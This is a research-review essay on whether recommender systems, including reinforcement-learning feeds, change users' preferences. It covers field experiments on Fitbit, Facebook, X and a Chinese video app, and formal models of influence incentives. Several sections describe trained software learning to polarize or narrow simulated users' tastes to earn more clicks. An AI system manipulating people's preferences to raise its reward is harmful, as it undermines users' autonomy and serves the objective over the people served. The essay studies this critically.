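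Adaptive prompts have had mixed results. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for physical activity*, a systematic review, combined four randomized trials and estimated a gain of 534 steps a day, with a confidence interval from −79 to 1,147. The individual estimates ranged from a loss of 202 steps to a gain of 1,327. Of seven micro-randomized trials, four found an effect within an hour of a prompt and three did not. Not all the systems in the review used RL.

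The largest trial of RL for this purpose comes from Google. Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, enrolled 13,463 American users of Fitbit, the company's activity tracker, who said they walked fewer than 8,000 steps a day. For 60 days, three groups received one message a day, in the morning or afternoon, on one of six themes such as planning or the benefits of exercise. The first group received random messages at random times. For the second, fixed rules selected messages using what each person had said at the start about their obstacles to exercise and preferred time. For the third, RL chose the theme and time. A control group received no messages.

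The RL system was a contextual bandit whose reward was the change from a person's usual step count in the 24 hours after a message. Participants could dismiss the messages, rate them, or turn notifications off.

| RL group compared with | Extra steps a day, month 1 | Extra steps a day, month 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No messages | 296 | 210 |
| Random messages | 218 | 147 (not significant) |
| Fixed rules | 238 | 135 (not significant) |

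The participants averaged about 5,600 steps a day beforehand, so the second month's gain over the control group, which received no messages, was nearly 4%. The control group itself gained about 390 steps in the first month, probably partly because spring had come and partly because people who join an exercise study already intend to walk more. Lee and colleagues analyzed only the 7,711 people (57%) who met the study's conditions and had enough step data, so the results may not apply to people who stopped wearing the tracker.

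The comparison with fixed rules is close to a direct test of what a hypernudge adds to an ordinary nudge. Adaptation had a clear but small advantage in the first month, and its advantage in the second may have been due to chance. This is weak support for the idea that adaptive nudges are extremely powerful. But the software could choose from only 12 actions once a day, and walking takes effort, whereas a feed can choose repeatedly from millions of items and the user only has to keep watching.

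People's impressions of personalization were also a poor guide to whether they had received any. In the exit survey, 37% of the RL group rated the messages' customization and relevance favourably, compared with 27% of the random group, 25% of the fixed group and 11% of the control group, which had received no messages.

### Which differences matter for autonomy

The Fitbit trial and a commercial feed differ in who chose the goal, what people know, how easily they can leave, and how large the effect is. To see why the goal matters, suppose a shopping centre secretly paid for the same walking messages to bring people past its shops. Participants might walk the same 210 extra steps and be just as healthy, but the software would be carrying out the shopping centre's plan instead of their own. It would continue to do so even if the two plans conflicted, for example by sending someone past a bakery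 they were trying to avoid.

Users can choose a goal without choosing everything the software does to reach it. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026), a paper on robots, distinguishes customization, where users set options, from adaptation, where the system makes the changes. The Fitbit participants joined a study meant to help them exercise, but the RL system chose their messages. The group with fixed rules usually got messages at the time of day they had asked for, while the RL group got them when the software predicted the most steps. Someone who wants to be more active might also have swimming in mind, which a step counter misses. Wanting to walk more also does not imply consent to a message that works by making people ashamed.

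Disclosure helps people notice such mismatches. Yeung imagines a cafeteria with a sign at the door explaining that the cafeteria displays healthy food prominently to help customers choose it. The sign discloses the nudge but might also weaken it. The philosopher Luc Bovens wrote that the psychological mechanisms behind nudges "work best in the dark". The Fitbit trial suggests that openness about the goal need not destroy the effect, because participants knew that the messages were meant to get them walking, though not how the software had picked each one. If a designer fears that a nudge would fail if people understood it, the designer has a reason to doubt that they would agree to it.

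An easy exit also matters, but it protects only people who have a reason to use it. Fitbit users could turn off the messages, and a larger share of the control group formally withdrew (13.5%) than of the study as a whole (11.3%), so the messages do not seem to have driven many people away. In the game with the two squares, players could click the other square at any time, but they didn't click it more often because the adversary had hidden the evidence that it was worth clicking. Someone whose feed never shows them what they are missing is in a similar position.

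The size of an effect shows how much is at stake but not whether the influence respects autonomy. A reminder that always gets someone to take the walk they had planned helps them govern their own life, while even a weak nudge away from their plans slightly reduces that control. Averages can also hide who is affected. Two extra clicks per thousand views are trivial if spread evenly but could be serious if most come from compulsive shoppers.

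In a better trial, researchers would ask people beforehand what they want to do, then measure how often the software moves them towards it and how often away. The Fitbit trial comes closest, since its participants had signed up for help with exercise. Meta's trial recorded whether people clicked but not what they had opened Facebook to do, so it could not distinguish movement towards people's goals from movement away from them.

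## Why a system may gain by changing what users want

The software in the game with two squares moved people towards its target without changing what they liked. A recommender might do better still by changing what people like. The argument for this has four steps:

1. A recommender's reward depends on how the user reacts, for example by clicking.
2. The user's reactions depend partly on what the user wants.
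3. What the recommender shows can change what the user wants.
4. A system that counts future reward can therefore gain by changing the user's wants.

The first two steps are hard to dispute, and the third needs to be tested in experiments on real people. The fourth assumes that some wants earn the system more reward than others, since otherwise it would gain nothing by changing them. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons to expect such differences. A service may have more content for some tastes than for others, and strong tastes may produce more engagement than mild ones. For example, a feed with 50,000 football videos and 40 bell-ringing videos will soon run out of videos for a bell-ringing fan, so it would earn more reward if that user came to prefer football.

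### Predictable users

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made a version of this argument well known in the book *Human Compatible* (2019). Russell argued that software trained to maximize clicks can get more clicks by changing people so that their clicks are easier to predict than by only showing them what they like. Russell added that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the software may push users towards the extremes.

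Suppose a woman wants politics on half her visits and cooking on the other half, and clicks only on videos that match her mood. A feed that can't detect her mood gets a click half the time, whatever it shows. If months of political videos leave her wanting politics on 90% of visits, the feed can show politics every time and get a click 90% of the time. It gains 40 clicks per hundred visits because her tastes have narrowed, even though she is no more interested in videos overall.

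A user's predictability benefits the system only if the user also clicks, since someone who never clicks is perfectly predictable. Extreme views are only one way to become predictable, and a devoted gardener's clicks may be as easy to predict as a political zealot's. Russell's argument therefore gives more reason to expect narrower tastes than extreme ones. Extremism would follow only if extreme views produced more reliable clicks than the other interests a feed could encourage, which is an empirical question.

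### Rewards that change with the user

An ordinary Markov decision process has one fixed reward function, so the same action in the same situation always gets the same score. This makes it a poor model of a user whose tastes change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) defines a dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) for such users. A DR-MDP has the usual states s and actions a, plus a set of cognitive states θ, which cover whatever affects the user's judgements, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The transition function, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), gives the joint probability of the next state and the next cognitive state, and each cognitive state has its own reward function, R(s, a, s′; θ).

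Because the action affects θ′, the system can change the person who scores it. The same action may earn different scores from different cognitive states, so somebody has to decide which scores count. The real-time objective takes each score from the user as they are at that moment and adds the scores up over a horizon of H steps:

U = R(s₀, a₀, s₁; θ₀) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂; θ₁) + … + R(s_H₋₁, a_H₋₁, s_H; θ_H₋₁)

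Carroll and colleagues argue that RL recommenders in effect maximize this sum, because a click always comes from the user's current self. They say an objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that scores best on it makes the user's cognitive state develop differently than it would have if the system had done nothing.

In their main example, a feed can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories at first, but one exposure turns him into a believer who wants more. If the feed then leaves him alone for a step, he returns to his original views. The first exposure scores −100, because the original Bob judges it. Each later exposure scores +100, because the believer judges it. Constant exposure over H steps therefore earns:

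−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2)

This is positive once H exceeds 2, but the feed could also have earned some reward by leaving Bob alone. The appendix shows how much in a fitness-app example that Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical to Bob's. In that example, doing nothing earns 10 per step, or 10H in total.

| Horizon (H) | Leave Bob alone | Expose him every step |
| --- | --- | --- |
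| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |
| 30 | 300 | 2,800 |

Influence scores higher than doing nothing when the horizon is three steps or longer. Over a single step, influence scores −100 and doing nothing scores 10, so a table elsewhere in the appendix that lists influence as best at every horizon in this example appears to be in error.

In the fitness version, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an app can nudge her to work out. She doesn't want the nudge, but after a workout she has more energy and welcomes further nudges. Many people would approve of the app's influence on Diana and object to the feed's influence on Bob, although the two examples use the same numbers. So a system's incentive to influence users doesn't prove that the influence is bad.

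The example makes influence look easier than it is in one respect, because a single video converts Bob. Suppose instead that each exposure has a 1% chance of converting him. Compared with leaving him alone, each exposure loses 110 points, and a conversion gains 90 points for every remaining step. Trying to convert him then raises the expected total only if the horizon is at least 124 steps. At one notification a day, that takes four months, but a heavy user of a short-video feed might get through 124 steps in an evening.

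In another respect, the example makes influence look harder. It scores the original Bob's disgust at −100, but software that counts clicks wouldn't register it on that scale. If he ignores the first conspiracy video, the software loses only the click it might have got from another video. The penalty would be larger only if he did something the reward counts against the video, such as reporting it or closing the app.

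Adding the two Bobs' scores together assumes that they use the same scale. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this is a questionable way to measure Bob's welfare. But software that counts clicks relies on the same assumption, since it gives a click from the believer the same weight as a click from the original Bob.

The real-time objective can even reward influence that the user opposes both before and after the change. In another of the paper's examples, the original user scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while the changed user scores them at 25 and 20, so both prefer inaction. Over three steps, constant inaction earns 15, but two steps of influence followed by one of inaction earn 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. A feed might gain in this way if it could make people restless and restless people clicked more on everything.

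Carroll and colleagues also prove a theorem about a user with two possible cognitive states, where the change from the original state to the other is permanent and chance plays no part. Suppose the system can earn a higher average reward per step after the change than it ever could by leaving the user unchanged. Then, if the horizon is long enough, every optimal policy changes the user.

The proof works because the system loses a limited amount of reward by changing the user, while the benefit continues at every later step. If the system loses 1,000 points by making a change and then gains 1 point a step, it recovers the loss after 1,000 steps. The theorem doesn't establish how long the horizon must be, and it may need to be longer than any company uses. The theorem also concerns the best possible policy, which software may fail to find.

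### Software that learned to polarize simulated readers

Researchers can use simulated users to test whether software would learn to change what users want. Kasirzadeh and Evans use the term "user tampering" for a recommender changing a user's preferences or opinions to earn more reward later. They simulated a feed that recommends 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The software earned a point for each click.

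They trained it on five simulated readers. The "strong left" reader, for example, began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the other two kinds. Whenever a left-wing reader saw a right-wing article, their chance of clicking on left-wing articles was multiplied by a random factor that averaged above 1, up to a limit of 75%. The same rule applied in reverse to right-wing readers. The software had data on how many articles it had recommended from each source and how many the reader had clicked on, but not on the rule or the reader's politics.

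Tampering with a reader's tastes could increase total clicks. Suppose each right-wing article raised the strong-left reader's chance of clicking on left-wing ones by a tenth. If the software showed 30 left-wing articles and left the reader's tastes alone, it would get 12 clicks on average. If it showed seven right-wing articles first, it would get less than one click from them, but the reader would then click on 75% of the 23 left-wing articles that followed, for a total of about 18 clicks.

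The trained software found a strategy of this kind. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed left-wing readers centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed their politics. In the second quarter, it showed them mostly right-wing articles, even though they rarely clicked on these. It then showed them mostly left-wing articles until the end. It did the reverse with right-wing readers, and it used the same strategy on readers who had not been part of its training.

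This result depends largely on the polarization rule. Kasirzadeh and Evans based the rule on research by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who reported in 2018 that seeing opposing views on social media can increase polarization. If Kasirzadeh and Evans had assumed that opposing articles make readers more moderate, the software would have gained little by showing those articles. The software didn't tamper with the centrist reader, but only because the rule didn't apply to centrists.

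Kasirzadeh and Evans used a simple form of Q-learning because it provably converges on the best policy. Large services need a version with deep neural networks, which lacks that guarantee. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the objective rewarded tampering in this simulation, but weaker evidence that industrial software would learn to tamper.

In another test, a simple rule recommended articles at random for the first third of the session, then stuck with the source that had the highest click rate. It got about as many clicks as the trained software. So a company might be able to give up deliberate polarization without losing many clicks, though the random phase will also have polarized some readers by accident. Retraining did not lead the software to a gentler policy, even though one with similar rewards was available.

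### Estimating the change before launch

In the 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues tried to predict, before a company released a recommender, how it would change its users. Their method starts with records of which items past users saw and which they chose. A neural network learns to estimate each user's current preferences from these records, and a fixed formula converts the preferences into a predicted choice. Researchers can then simulate a new recommender, which offers the user a list of items. The network and formula predict the user's choice, and that choice is added to the user's history for the next round.

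The test of the method used simulated people whose tastes changed according to a model from economics. RL made the whole group's tastes converge on one point. A one-step recommender had the same effect to a lesser degree, even though it ignored future reward. With random recommendations, tastes stayed more varied and drifted in the opposite direction.

Carroll and colleagues used the random feed as a rough substitute for having no recommender, and called the changes under it "natural preference shifts". To measure how far a feed had moved a user, they valued each chosen item using the tastes the user had developed, and compared that with its value under the tastes the user would have had after natural shifts. Suppose a man chooses a video that he now values at 8 but would have valued at 3 after a month of random recommendations. The video adds 5 to the measured distance. Developers can include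 this distance as a penalty when training a recommender, so that it still earns reward for engagement but earns less when that engagement depends on having changed the user.

On the metric for unwanted shifts, the RL recommender scored 35% worse than the one-step recommender, which scored 40% worse than the penalized one. The penalized recommender's lead is unsurprising because it was trained to avoid the kind of shift the metric counts. The comparison between the RL and one-step recommenders is more informative because neither was trained on the metric.

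The network predicted changes in taste almost as well as a method that knew the simulated users' true rules of change. Researchers couldn't check this with real people, because they see choices and never the preferences behind them. The approach also relies on the formula that connects choices to preferences. If people often watch what they wish they hadn't, the formula will count temptation as preference. The penalty also discourages welcome changes along with unwelcome ones. A feed that introduced someone to opera would be penalized if random recommendations would never have done so.

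Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much systems manipulate users' preferences in practice. Their simulation shows how a company could look for such manipulation, but it doesn't estimate how much the company would find.

### Systems that look one step ahead

Most large recommenders score each item by the user's immediate response, so an argument about future reward applies to them only in part. In the conspiracy example, software that looks only one step ahead won't convert the original Bob, because showing him a conspiracy video scores −100, which is worse than 10. But if a friend converts him, the same software will keep him converted by showing him one conspiracy video after another, because each scores 100 and leaving him alone would score −100.

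One-step software can also have an incentive to change users when the change brings an immediate gain. In the 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with clickbait, which attracts more clicks at first but leaves users disillusioned with the recommendations. Suppose that trusting users click on 10% of news items and 15% of clickbait items. After being shown one clickbait item, they permanently lose their trust and click on only 4% of news items and 2% of clickbait. One-step software shows clickbait first, because 15% is more than 10%, and then news. If a hundred users are shown ten items each, they click 15 + 9 × 4 = 51 times.

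Software that plans two items ahead starts with news, because news followed by clickbait earns 25 clicks, while clickbait followed by news earns 15 + 4 = 19. If it makes a new two-item plan before every item, the clickbait always stays second, so it shows only news and earns 100 clicks over ten items. In this example, a longer planning horizon removes the incentive to change users. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. The clickbait example only loosely fits the idea of changing what people want, since users lose trust in the service and may like good journalism as much as ever.

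Lengthening the horizon can remove one kind of influence and introduce another. A system that plans far enough ahead to avoid clickbait may also be able to find a sequence of recommendations that builds a compulsive habit. Some influence increases total reward only at medium horizons. In one of the appendix examples, influence loses 10 points on each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one point each step, while doing nothing earns 1 point a step. Influence earns more in total only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. So engineers can't find a safe horizon without knowing what kinds of influence are possible and how long the effects last.

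It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system optimizes. Many recommenders score each item separately but use a long-term measure, such as how long the user's session will last, as YouTube did in 2016. In the first round of training, the software learns which videos led to long sessions under the old recommendations. It then shows those videos more often, and engineers retrain it on the new sessions. In the second round, it learns which videos lead to long sessions when better-chosen videos follow them. Carroll and colleagues show that if the predictions are accurate enough, repeated retraining produces the same policy as RL over the full period the measure covers.

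A system trained this way on session time picks only the next video, but its effective horizon is the whole session. A measure such as return visits could extend that horizon to weeks. In practice, the predictions are imperfect, tastes and content keep changing, and other programs filter and reorder the results. Nobody has established how much these factors weaken the effect.

The way engineers select between versions of a system can have a similar effect. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines programs that change the data they will later receive, a change known as auto-induced distributional shift. A recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can improve its score by making better predictions or by changing its audience so that their clicks are easier to predict, much as Russell feared.

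Population-based training trains many copies of a program side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with duplicates of the best fifth. In one test of this method, a program could cooperate with its future self by losing half a point immediately to gain a full point on the next step. A program that considers only the current step's score should never do this, and simple learners trained on their own hardly ever did. With population-based training and a large population, programs often cooperated, because those benefiting from their earlier cooperation scored well and were kept.

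Even without this selection, Q-learning with a one-step horizon kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. Because the algorithm usually repeated its previous action, it tended to cooperate just when earlier cooperation was increasing its reward, and it attributed that increase to its current action.

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news feed that predicted which type of article each user would click on. Showing a type of article in the top position always increased the user's interest in it. Users became more likely to return if they liked the top article and less likely if they didn't. Over 20 runs, population-based training made the software accurate sooner than ordinary training did, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. The audience changed faster too, and after a few hundred steps it usually consisted of a single type of user. The software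 could therefore become more accurate partly by losing users whose clicks were hard to predict.

Krueger and colleagues built these changes into the simulation, so some change would have happened under any training method. They found that selection increased the changes, but only among programs that were already more than 60% accurate. The results also depended on starting with a roughly even mix of users and on the audience changing faster than individual interests.

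When a company tests two versions of a feed side by side, a version that profitably changes its users' tastes also gets credit for the gain, as long as each user stays with one version throughout. Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this in their experiments by moving each program to a different copy of the simulation at every step, so that the benefit of any change one program caused went to another. This worked in the simple tests but not in the simulated news feed.

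### Accidental and deliberate influence

The designers rewarded these systems for clicks or accurate predictions, not for changing users. Influence was either a means of earning more reward or a side effect. A designer can also reward influence directly.

*Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, a master's thesis (Sparr, 2022), set up both cases in one simulation. Each simulated user had a political position between −1 (far left) and 1 (far right). Content close to a user's position pulled them towards it, and content more than 1 point away pushed them further away. For example, a user at 0.2 would move right after seeing an article at 0.5, and also after seeing one at −0.9. Users were most likely to click on content close to their position, and might leave for good after too many recommendations they didn't click on.

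Sparr trained three RL recommenders. The first earned a point for every click, as an ordinary feed might. The second earned points only for clicks on far-left or far-right content, and the third only for clicks on content near the centre. Moderates rarely click on extreme content, and extremists rarely click on moderate content. Sparr's choice of which clicks to count therefore meant that the second recommender could earn more by making users more extreme, and the third by making them more moderate.

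Sparr also tested a simple rule with no learned plan, which tried different kinds of content for 25 recommendations and then always showed the kind with the highest click rate. Nearly all users stayed for the full 500 steps, and their positions collapsed into seven narrow ranges, which Sparr compared to echo chambers. The rule ignored future clicks and had no political goal. It still changed what users believed, because it kept showing them the same kind of content and the simulation assumed that content near a user's position draws the user toward it.

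The distinction affects what engineers can do about influence. If software changes users because the change raises its future reward, a shorter planning horizon or a penalty may remove that incentive. A shorter horizon would not affect Sparr's simple rule, which already ignored the future. If the designer wants the change, the remedy is to change that goal or stop the designer from pursuing it. Seeking influence can be acceptable, since a language course or a therapy app may exist to change its users, who have chosen it for that reason.

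Deliberate influence can also be easier to spot. If a reward function counts only clicks on extreme content, anyone who reads it can see which way it will push people, but they can't see this from a reward of one point per click. To detect influence that nobody asked for, Kasirzadeh and Evans propose comparing the trained software with what the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' preferences. If the two would recommend different things in the same situation, the software is exploiting its effect on users. Researchers can easily make this comparison in a simulation, where they can switch the effect off. For a real feed, they would first need to know how recommendations change users' preferences.

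## Whether feeds change people: the experiments

Suppose a man's video feed goes from 10% cooking to 20% over two months, and he watches twice as many cooking videos as before. He may have come to like cooking more. He may have liked it all along, and the software has only just detected this. Or there may be more good cooking videos available, perhaps because a holiday is coming. His viewing record looks much the same in each case, but his tastes have changed only in the first.

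### Separating people from software

Researchers can control for changes in supply by randomly assigning people to different feeds over the same period. Both groups then have access to the same new videos and live through the same news, so neither the videos nor the news explains a difference between the groups. Random assignment doesn't show whether people's tastes or the software's estimates have changed, because each feed keeps learning from its own users' clicks.

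Dividing viewing into two parts helps a little:

Videos watched = videos recommended × share of recommended videos watched

If the man used to watch 12 of 40 recommended cooking videos a week and now watches 24 of 80, he still watches 30% of them, and the software is offering him more. If he now watches 24 of 40, he is more likely to watch each video he is offered. He may like cooking more, but the software may also have become better at picking cooking videos for him.

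Measuring preferences is safer where the software can't affect the answer. Researchers can survey people, or show everyone the same list of videos and record what they choose. They can also study the software without people by using bots, or automated accounts. Bots have no tastes, so if a bot's recommendations drift, the cause must be the software or the supply of content.

In a study published in 2024, Hosseinmardi and colleagues gave bots the viewing histories of real YouTube users, then had them choose only from the recommendations. According to The Brighter Side of News' *YouTube’s algorithm isn’t radicalizing people, study finds*, these bots watched less partisan content on average than the users they had copied. Brown (2024), in *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*, quotes a co-author, Manoel Ribeiro, drawing the same conclusion about radical videos. Liu, Hu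 and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, note that YouTube's recommendations soon stopped reflecting an extremist history once a bot switched to moderate videos.

This is good evidence that users' own choices, not YouTube's recommendations at the time, accounted for the extra partisan viewing. It doesn't show where those users' tastes came from, and years of earlier recommendations may have helped form them.

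### A sleep reminder that kept people up

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, analyzed an experiment on one of China's largest short-video services. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the company raised the ranking scores of these videos for a random 10% of its users, but only between 1 and 5 a.m. The boost ended for each user once a reminder had appeared in their feed. Luo and colleagues studied 200,000 users, half of them from the boosted group.

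About 18% of the boosted group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. During the campaign, the boosted group spent 14.75% more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. than the control group, and 2.18% more time on it overall. Only about 16 in every 100 users received a reminder because of the boost, so Luo and colleagues estimate that those users' night-time use rose by about 93%. The boost did not cover live streams, and it had no detectable effect on time spent watching them or on people who never opened the app at night.

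After the campaign ended, total use stayed 0.8% to 1.0% higher for about six weeks before the difference faded. Night-time use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

Luo and colleagues think that the software had been showing some users too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it. The sleep campaign's reminders produced new reactions for the software to learn from, much as exploration does in reinforcement learning.

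Changes in the feed fit this explanation. Over the next eight weeks, the share of recommendations that went to games was 3.9% larger than in the control group, and the share that went to books was 2.4% smaller. Across 38 categories, those that celebrity fans had already been seeing tended to gain the most. People also watched a larger share of what the software recommended in almost every category. Luo and colleagues found no significant evidence that this increase was greatest in categories related to celebrity content, as it should have been if the celebrities had simply advertised that content. They concluded that the software had become better at choosing videos within each category.

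Luo and colleagues could not observe the software learning, so they inferred it from what people saw and did. Other explanations could account for part of the result. The boosted group used the app more at night, and the software takes the time of day into account, so some of the shift towards games may reflect what it usually shows at that time. A week of late nights could also have started a habit. The researchers expected the largest effect on users who had been seeing a moderate amount of celebrity content, but these users did not differ from the rest by a statistically significant amount.

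If their explanation is right, the software found tastes that people already had. It then satisfied those tastes at an hour when many of them might have preferred to sleep, although nobody asked them whether they did.

The experiment also shows why other trials need careful interpretation. Higher engagement after a temporary change doesn't prove that people have changed, because the software may have changed. A trial that ends when the temporary change ends can miss what the software does with the new data. Because this kind of software learns from all its users together, the control group's feed may also shift, which makes the measured difference too small.

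### Changing which side people hear from

Most of the large survey experiments on feeds concern politics. During the 2020 US election, academics ran several of them with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved consenting users from the usual ranked feeds to feeds that showed the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on both services. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political knowledge, polarization and other key attitudes did not change significantly over three months.

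Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, ran an experiment on 23,377 Facebook users from 24 September to 23 December 2020. They showed the treatment group less from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. These sources supplied 36.2% of what the treatment group saw, compared with 53.7% for the control group. The researchers found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and belief in false claims, and could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. Participants partly offset the change by engaging at a higher rate with the like-minded posts they still saw. Another experiment in the series removed reshared posts, which did not change political attitudes either, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

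Liu and colleagues made recommendations more one-sided instead. They built a website that resembled YouTube and ran four experiments on it with 8,883 Americans. In three of these, people watched up to five real videos about gun control or the minimum wage, choosing each new video from four recommendations. Some participants got two recommendations from each side of the issue, while others got three from the same side as the video they had just watched and one from the other side. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average, and participants answered survey questions roughly a week beforehand and again right afterwards.

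The slanted recommendations raised the liberal share of the videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the liberal share of those that conservatives chose by 12. Opinions barely moved. The experiments could reliably detect opinion shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The only significant shifts were 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video, and both came from the same experiment.

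In the fourth experiment, 1,032 people watched a fixed series of videos about the minimum wage. A series that grew steadily more extreme had no more effect than one that stayed at the same level. Moderates' opinions did depend on which side the videos came from, so the videos could persuade people and the survey could detect the effect.

The website did not learn from anyone's clicks, so a change in answers had to come from the people rather than from a changing estimate of them. This makes the result easy to interpret, but it limits what the experiments can show about personalization, because the recommendations did not depend on anyone's viewing history beyond the current video and no software searched for what would work on a particular person.

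Real readers react less consistently to seeing opposing views than the simulated readers that software learned to polarize. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) cites one large field experiment in which seeing opposing views increased polarization and another in which it reduced polarization.

### Turning an algorithm on

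The Meta experiments removed the ranked feed for people who had probably used one for years. If a feed's influence lasts, removing the feed may not undo it.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of turning the algorithm on and of turning it off. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which showed the newest posts from accounts they followed. The researchers randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the experiment. About three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one, so the assignment turned the algorithm off for some people and on for others.

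| Outcome | Turning the algorithm on | Turning it off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prioritizes issues important to Republicans | +4.7 points | +0.9 (not significant) |
| Calls the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 (not significant) |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 points | −0.8 (not significant) |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 (not significant) |

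Turning the algorithm on shifted opinions about policy and current events 0.12 SD in a conservative direction overall. Turning it off changed them by only 0.02 SD, an estimate precise enough to rule out a 0.12 SD shift back. Neither turning it on nor turning it off had a significant effect on party loyalty or hostility towards the other party.

The accounts people followed may explain why the effect went only one way. The algorithm showed more conservative posts than the chronological feed did, and far fewer posts from news organizations (11% of the feed instead of 27%). People who switched to the algorithm began following more conservative activists, and they would still see those activists' posts if they switched back. At the end of the experiment, their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never left the chronological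 setting.

The algorithm can therefore keep influencing people through their own choices. They followed these accounts voluntarily, and many may be glad they did, but they chose from what the algorithm had shown them. Someone who turns it off to regain control of their feed still follows many of the accounts it selected.

The results for turning the algorithm on come from about 1,200 people who had been using the chronological feed. X's default was the algorithmic feed, so most of them had presumably chosen the chronological feed deliberately, and they may therefore have reacted differently from other users. Gauthier and colleagues found the same asymmetry after adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics, but they could not adjust for a trait such as wanting more control. Most of the effect seems to have come from Republicans and independents. The experiment also covered only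 X in 2023, and another company's algorithm might favour different politics or none.

The results from X and Facebook conflict less than they seem to. The shift on X was 0.12 standard deviations, about the smallest effect that Nyhan and colleagues could rule out in the Facebook experiment. The two experiments also measured different attitudes. Hostility towards the other party did not change on either service.

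### Moving hostile posts up and down

Piccardi and colleagues did change that hostility by reordering people's feeds on X, as they reported in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (*Science*, November 2025). They used a large language model to check political posts for eight attitudes, such as hostility towards the other party, opposition to bipartisanship and support for undemocratic practices. As each feed loaded, a browser extension moved posts that expressed at least four of these attitudes further down for some participants and added more such posts for others.

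The researchers recruited participants in July and August 2024, during the US election campaign, and 1,256 finished the study. Participants used their unaltered feeds for three days, and then the changes ran for seven. In one experiment, 727 people either had these posts moved down or kept their usual feed. In the other, 529 people either got more of the posts or kept their usual feed. Moving the posts down reduced the number of them that people saw by 91%, and adding more increased it by 23%.

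At the end, participants rated how warmly they felt towards supporters of the other party, from 0 to 100. Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Those who had seen more were 2.48 degrees colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues equate each change with about three years of the long-term trend in Americans' feelings towards the other party. This comparison concerns only the size of the changes, because the final survey came the day after the experiment ended and couldn't show whether they lasted.

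Emotions changed more briefly. In short surveys inside the feed, seeing fewer hostile posts lowered people's ratings of their own anger by about 5 points out of 100, and seeing more raised them by about the same amount. At the end of the week, the researchers found no significant difference in the emotions people associated with social media. Milli and colleagues found that tweets chosen by Twitter's ranking made people feel worse about the other side just after reading them, but did not establish whether the feeling lasted.

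About 74% of participants, including those in the control groups, said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, so the experiment is a fairly clear case of people being influenced without noticing. But the influence was modest. Removing nine-tenths of the most hostile political posts warmed feelings by about two degrees.

A researcher quoted by Science Media Centre España thinks this reconciles the earlier results, because changing which side people hear from often does little, while reducing the hostility they see has a measurable effect. That explanation is incomplete, since Nyhan and colleagues' change also reduced how much uncivil language people saw, without reducing their hostility to the other party. Perhaps the reduction was too small, or the posts in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment did more damage than ordinary rudeness does. The timing may also have mattered, because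 it was the middle of an election campaign and the people Piccardi and colleagues recruited already had a lot of politics in their feeds.

### Tastes, habits and reinforcement learning

Political posts made up only about 7% of the median Facebook user's feed in 2020. The stronger worry about personal autonomy is that a feed could change what people enjoy, how they spend their evenings and what they think is worth doing. The experiments above provide less evidence about such changes.

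The sleep-reminder experiment provides some evidence on tastes. The 3.9% gain for games was relative, raising their share of recommendations from about 3.9% to about 4.1%. At the service's average of 400 videos a day, that is roughly four extra games videos a week. This is an average over the whole group, and most people in it never received a reminder, so the change was probably larger for those who did. Even so, the experiment does not show feeds narrowing to a few topics. Luo and colleagues note that earlier field experiments on variety gave mixed results that depended heavily on the algorithm's design.

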